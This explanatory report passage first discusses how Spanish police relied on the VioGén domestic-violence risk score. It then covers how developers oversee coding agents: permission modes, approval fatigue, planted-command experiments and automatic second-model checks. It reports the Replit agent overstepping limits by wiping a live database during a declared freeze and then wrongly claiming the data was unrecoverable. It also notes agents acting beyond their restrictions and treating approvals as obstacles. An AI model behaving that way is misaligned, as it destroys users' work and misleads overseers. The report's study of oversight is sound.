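The 95% figure is evidence about how officers treated an earlier system. On 15 January 2025 the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the interior ministry's security department, issued a new protocol for assessing risk. The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) calls the current version VioGén-2. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) links the overhaul to press scrutiny of how heavily police relied on the score.

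The Spanish agreement rate also doesn't show how much the score influenced officers. The Wisconsin judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the judge couldn't see it, so some Spanish officers must have agreed with the computer because they would have chosen the same risk level on their own. To find out how many, the police would have to let some officers assess women before seeing the computer's level. Spanish law gave the ministry little reason to check. A 2015 law requires oversight and audits of automated decisions by public authorities, but only where no human takes part, so VioGén falls outside it even if the officer almost never intervenes.

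Some women were killed after the police accepted a low risk score. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband had regularly punched and kicked her. In Madrid in 2022, an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, she went home, and her husband later killed her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports a series of low-risk cases since 2007 that ended in the killing of women or children.

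Hemid needed an officer to overrule the computer, but overruling it can also leave a woman less protected. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and Civil Guard officers, without making further inquiries, reduced it to "not appreciated", meaning no noticeable risk. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for the poor protection she received.

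These cases do not prove that officers would have judged better without the score. Even a good system will rate some women who are later killed as lowest risk, because that group is so large. El Cronista's *Violencia machista* counts 33,548 women at low risk. If their yearly risk of being killed were only 1 in 5,000, about seven of them would die each year. AlgorithmWatch notes that victims' organisations reject the idea of low risk altogether, because an abuser may see a police report as a challenge.

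Officers also have almost no chance to learn which low scores to distrust. Partners or former partners killed 1,126 women in Spain from 2003 to 2021, about 59 a year. If half of those women had an active case, there would be about 30 killings a year among the 77,213 active cases that El Cronista reports, or one in 2,600. An officer following 100 women would see one such killing about every 26 years. In Dane County, a quarter of the cases involved a new crime, so a judge who wanted feedback could get much more of it.

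The ministry's own data can mislead in a similar way. Martínez, García and colleagues considered whether women born abroad suffer less repeated violence or just return to the police less often, in which case VioGén would underestimate their danger. They found that between 2015 and 2021, killings by partners after an earlier report were five times as common among women born abroad as among women born in Spain. An officer who notices that a woman is afraid to come back has the sort of information that the better American judges used, and a good reason to raise her risk level.

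Under the 2025 protocol, less depends on the officer noticing a mistaken rating. The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) lists four risk levels (low, medium, high and extreme), each with compulsory protection measures, and the "not appreciated" level is gone. A woman whom both the computer and the officer wrongly rate as low risk should now get at least some protection. By El Cronista's count, 46,040 women had police protection, nearly three quarters of them at the low level, while about 31,000 other active cases had none.

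## Coding agents: what users do with approval requests

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, often on the programmer's own computer. A programmer who uses one may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026.

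The software that asks for approval can record the answers, so the companies that make coding agents know a lot about what reviewers do. But these companies sell the agents and benefit when users leave the agents running longer, so their figures should be read with some care.

### From asking every time to never asking

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several permission settings for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. A developer might ask the agent to fix a date error on a hotel's booking site. The agent edits a file, runs a command that tests the site, and then tries to replace the team's shared copy of the project with its own version. This last step, called a force push, can wipe out colleagues' work.

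| Setting | Edit a file in the project | Run the test | Force push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Auto | Goes ahead | A second AI model decides | The second model blocks it unless the developer specifically asked for it |
| Don't ask | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses unless a rule allows it |
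| Bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

There is also a plan mode, where the agent studies the project and proposes changes but normally can't edit anything until the developer approves the plan. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law.

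Even with permissions bypassed, the agent normally has to ask before deleting something like the user's whole home directory. If nobody answers within two minutes, the software refuses the command. Another setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions", removes this request too.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate controls that Claude Code's settings partly combine. According to OpenAI, a sandbox determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can change and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy determines when it must ask for approval, for instance before it leaves the sandbox. A user can send the requests to a second agent, or switch off both the sandbox and the requests, which OpenAI calls "full access".

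Anthropic points out that the program around the model enforces Claude Code's permission rules, so a prompt can't change them. In auto mode, though, a prompt can affect what gets blocked. If the developer writes "don't push", the second model treats that as a reason to block a push. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic tells developers who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the command.

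### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

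Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his approval, but it had working access to the live database, and no part of the software checked whether a freeze was in force. Lemkin complained publicly that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the database an agent uses during development from the live one, and Masad promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. The planning mode is closer to what Lemkin had asked for, but separating the databases protects better because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores the user's instructions.

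*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists the Replit deletion among agents' irreversible errors, but it was reversible, though only because a backup existed. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their agents had sometimes acted beyond their restrictions.

An approval gate would have shown Lemkin the command before it ran. Whether that would have saved the data depends on how carefully people read such requests.

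### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The 3% override rate is as ambiguous here as it was at the bank, because most requests concern safe, routine commands. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to disagree with it.

Plan approvals and command approvals differ partly in what the developer sees. A plan explains an approach in words, and the developer probably has an opinion about it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some commands reveal almost nothing about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but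 runs whatever code is in that file.

That paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). According to the paper, users turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

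Many users also set their agents to ask less often. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts a Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

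*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

People also use full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed accounts opened after September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

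That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who stops an agent for taking too long may never have looked at its commands.

### Careful with the code, less careful with the commands

Developers often check an agent's code line by line, but a command can read a password or delete a folder without leaving any trace in that code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how closely they reviewed both the code and the actions they were asked to approve. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not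 statistically significant.

Among users who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

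The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits and can't show cause and effect. Some developers may have sensibly decided that certain actions are harmless on their machines. That is harder to believe about reading files that contain passwords and other secrets, which 21% often let the agent do without close review. Developers who inspected a "diff", a display of the lines the agent had changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

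Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most rarely watched the agent work. Afterwards they relied on shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent where they knew too little to judge. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding they "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked.

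### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this by planting an error, the method that AESIA recommends for training reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

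The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's second model, which blocked 937, or 89%. Its published figures also allow a comparison of the two, case by case:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped only 6, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, but the two tended to miss the same commands. Asking a person to approve every command the check had passed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

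Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers on real projects may do better, though they would have to do far better to match the automatic check.

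Inattention is understandable when dangerous requests are rare. If a developer gets 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about every 20 working days. Reading each request for 15 seconds would take 25 minutes a day, or more than eight hours for each dangerous command. That time might be well spent if the command would have wiped a live database, but on any given day the developer has no reason to expect such a command. At the testers' catch rate, a dangerous command would get through about every 23 working days, compared with about every 180 at the automatic check's rate.

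### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Fatigue within a session could pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", a slower and more serious effect. They apply Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use AI agents, saying that these users lose the skill and alertness they need to check the agents' work. Beginners may never acquire the skill.

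Mitchell and colleagues add that people's approvals could make careful review harder still. Companies use these approvals as one signal when they train and evaluate models, and tired users tend to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training could favour agents that produce them.

The studies they cite measured only parts of this. One recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. An observational study of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after exposure to AI comes closer, but such a study can't easily rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues spoke to each developer once, so they documented shortcuts but didn't show that the shortcuts grew worse with use.

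The long-term decline in the abilities of people who oversee agents is therefore an inference, and so is the training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". A direct test would check whether the same developers catch planted dangerous commands, and how well they work unaided, both now and a year later. So far the best support is indirect. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, supports a premise of the loop. It concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so companies should not treat it as a sign of what users want.

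Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the makers of agents and the organisations that use them:

- People record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and presents it for review as a whole, so that people answer fewer requests.
- The organisation watches for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors.
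- Staff regularly do the work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody approves output from which they personally benefit, and managers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

They admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. The last remedy is the hardest to apply to coding agents, because the developer who approves a command is usually the one who wants the task finished. A company could have a colleague approve important changes, but this isn't possible for a developer who works alone.

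Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections in the paper. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that users seldom study every detail and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. The third is that well-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight today.

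Anthropic's experiment suggests a different objection, that a decline in people's ability to catch dangerous commands matters less if software already catches far more of them than people do. Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks to supplement people on points that need no judgement, whereas Anthropic's second model makes judgements, such as whether a user's request covers a particular deletion. Their argument still applies to the many decisions this model does not make, such as whether the agent has solved the right problem in a way the team can maintain.

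### Letting software answer the requests

Makers of coding agents have responded by confining the agents and letting a second model answer most of the approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a second agent, called Auto-review, approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

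Auto-review judges each request by what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. OpenAI keeps it separate from the main agent because that agent's training rewards finishing the task, which can lead it to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't affect it directly.

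Both companies publish error rates:

| Automatic check | What it faced | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent overreaching | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Invented attacks that tried to run code or steal data | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Synthetic attacks from the firm Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

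Each figure depends on the test, so the table can't show whose check is better. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic had used some of them to make the improvements. For ordinary use, Anthropic earlier reported that its check missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the check did not cover file edits. Auto mode still allows most edits inside the project folder without checking them.

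Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's finding, but users had chosen their own settings, and flagged sessions are not typical.

When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, and the developer can see the refusal and overrule it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on. If the check wrongly allows a dangerous action, nobody is asked to approve it, so the developer is at best a human on the loop, and only if they are watching.

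The few requests that reach a person may get more attention than a hundred routine ones would, although nobody has yet published a test of this. They also arrive when the developer most wants the agent to get past an obstacle. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

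In auto mode, developers can write a rule that always forces an approval request for a certain command, such as one that updates the live site. The rule matches the text of the command, so an agent that reaches the site's database through a different command may not trigger it. To be sure that a person approves every change to its live data, a team has to keep the database password out of the agent's reach.
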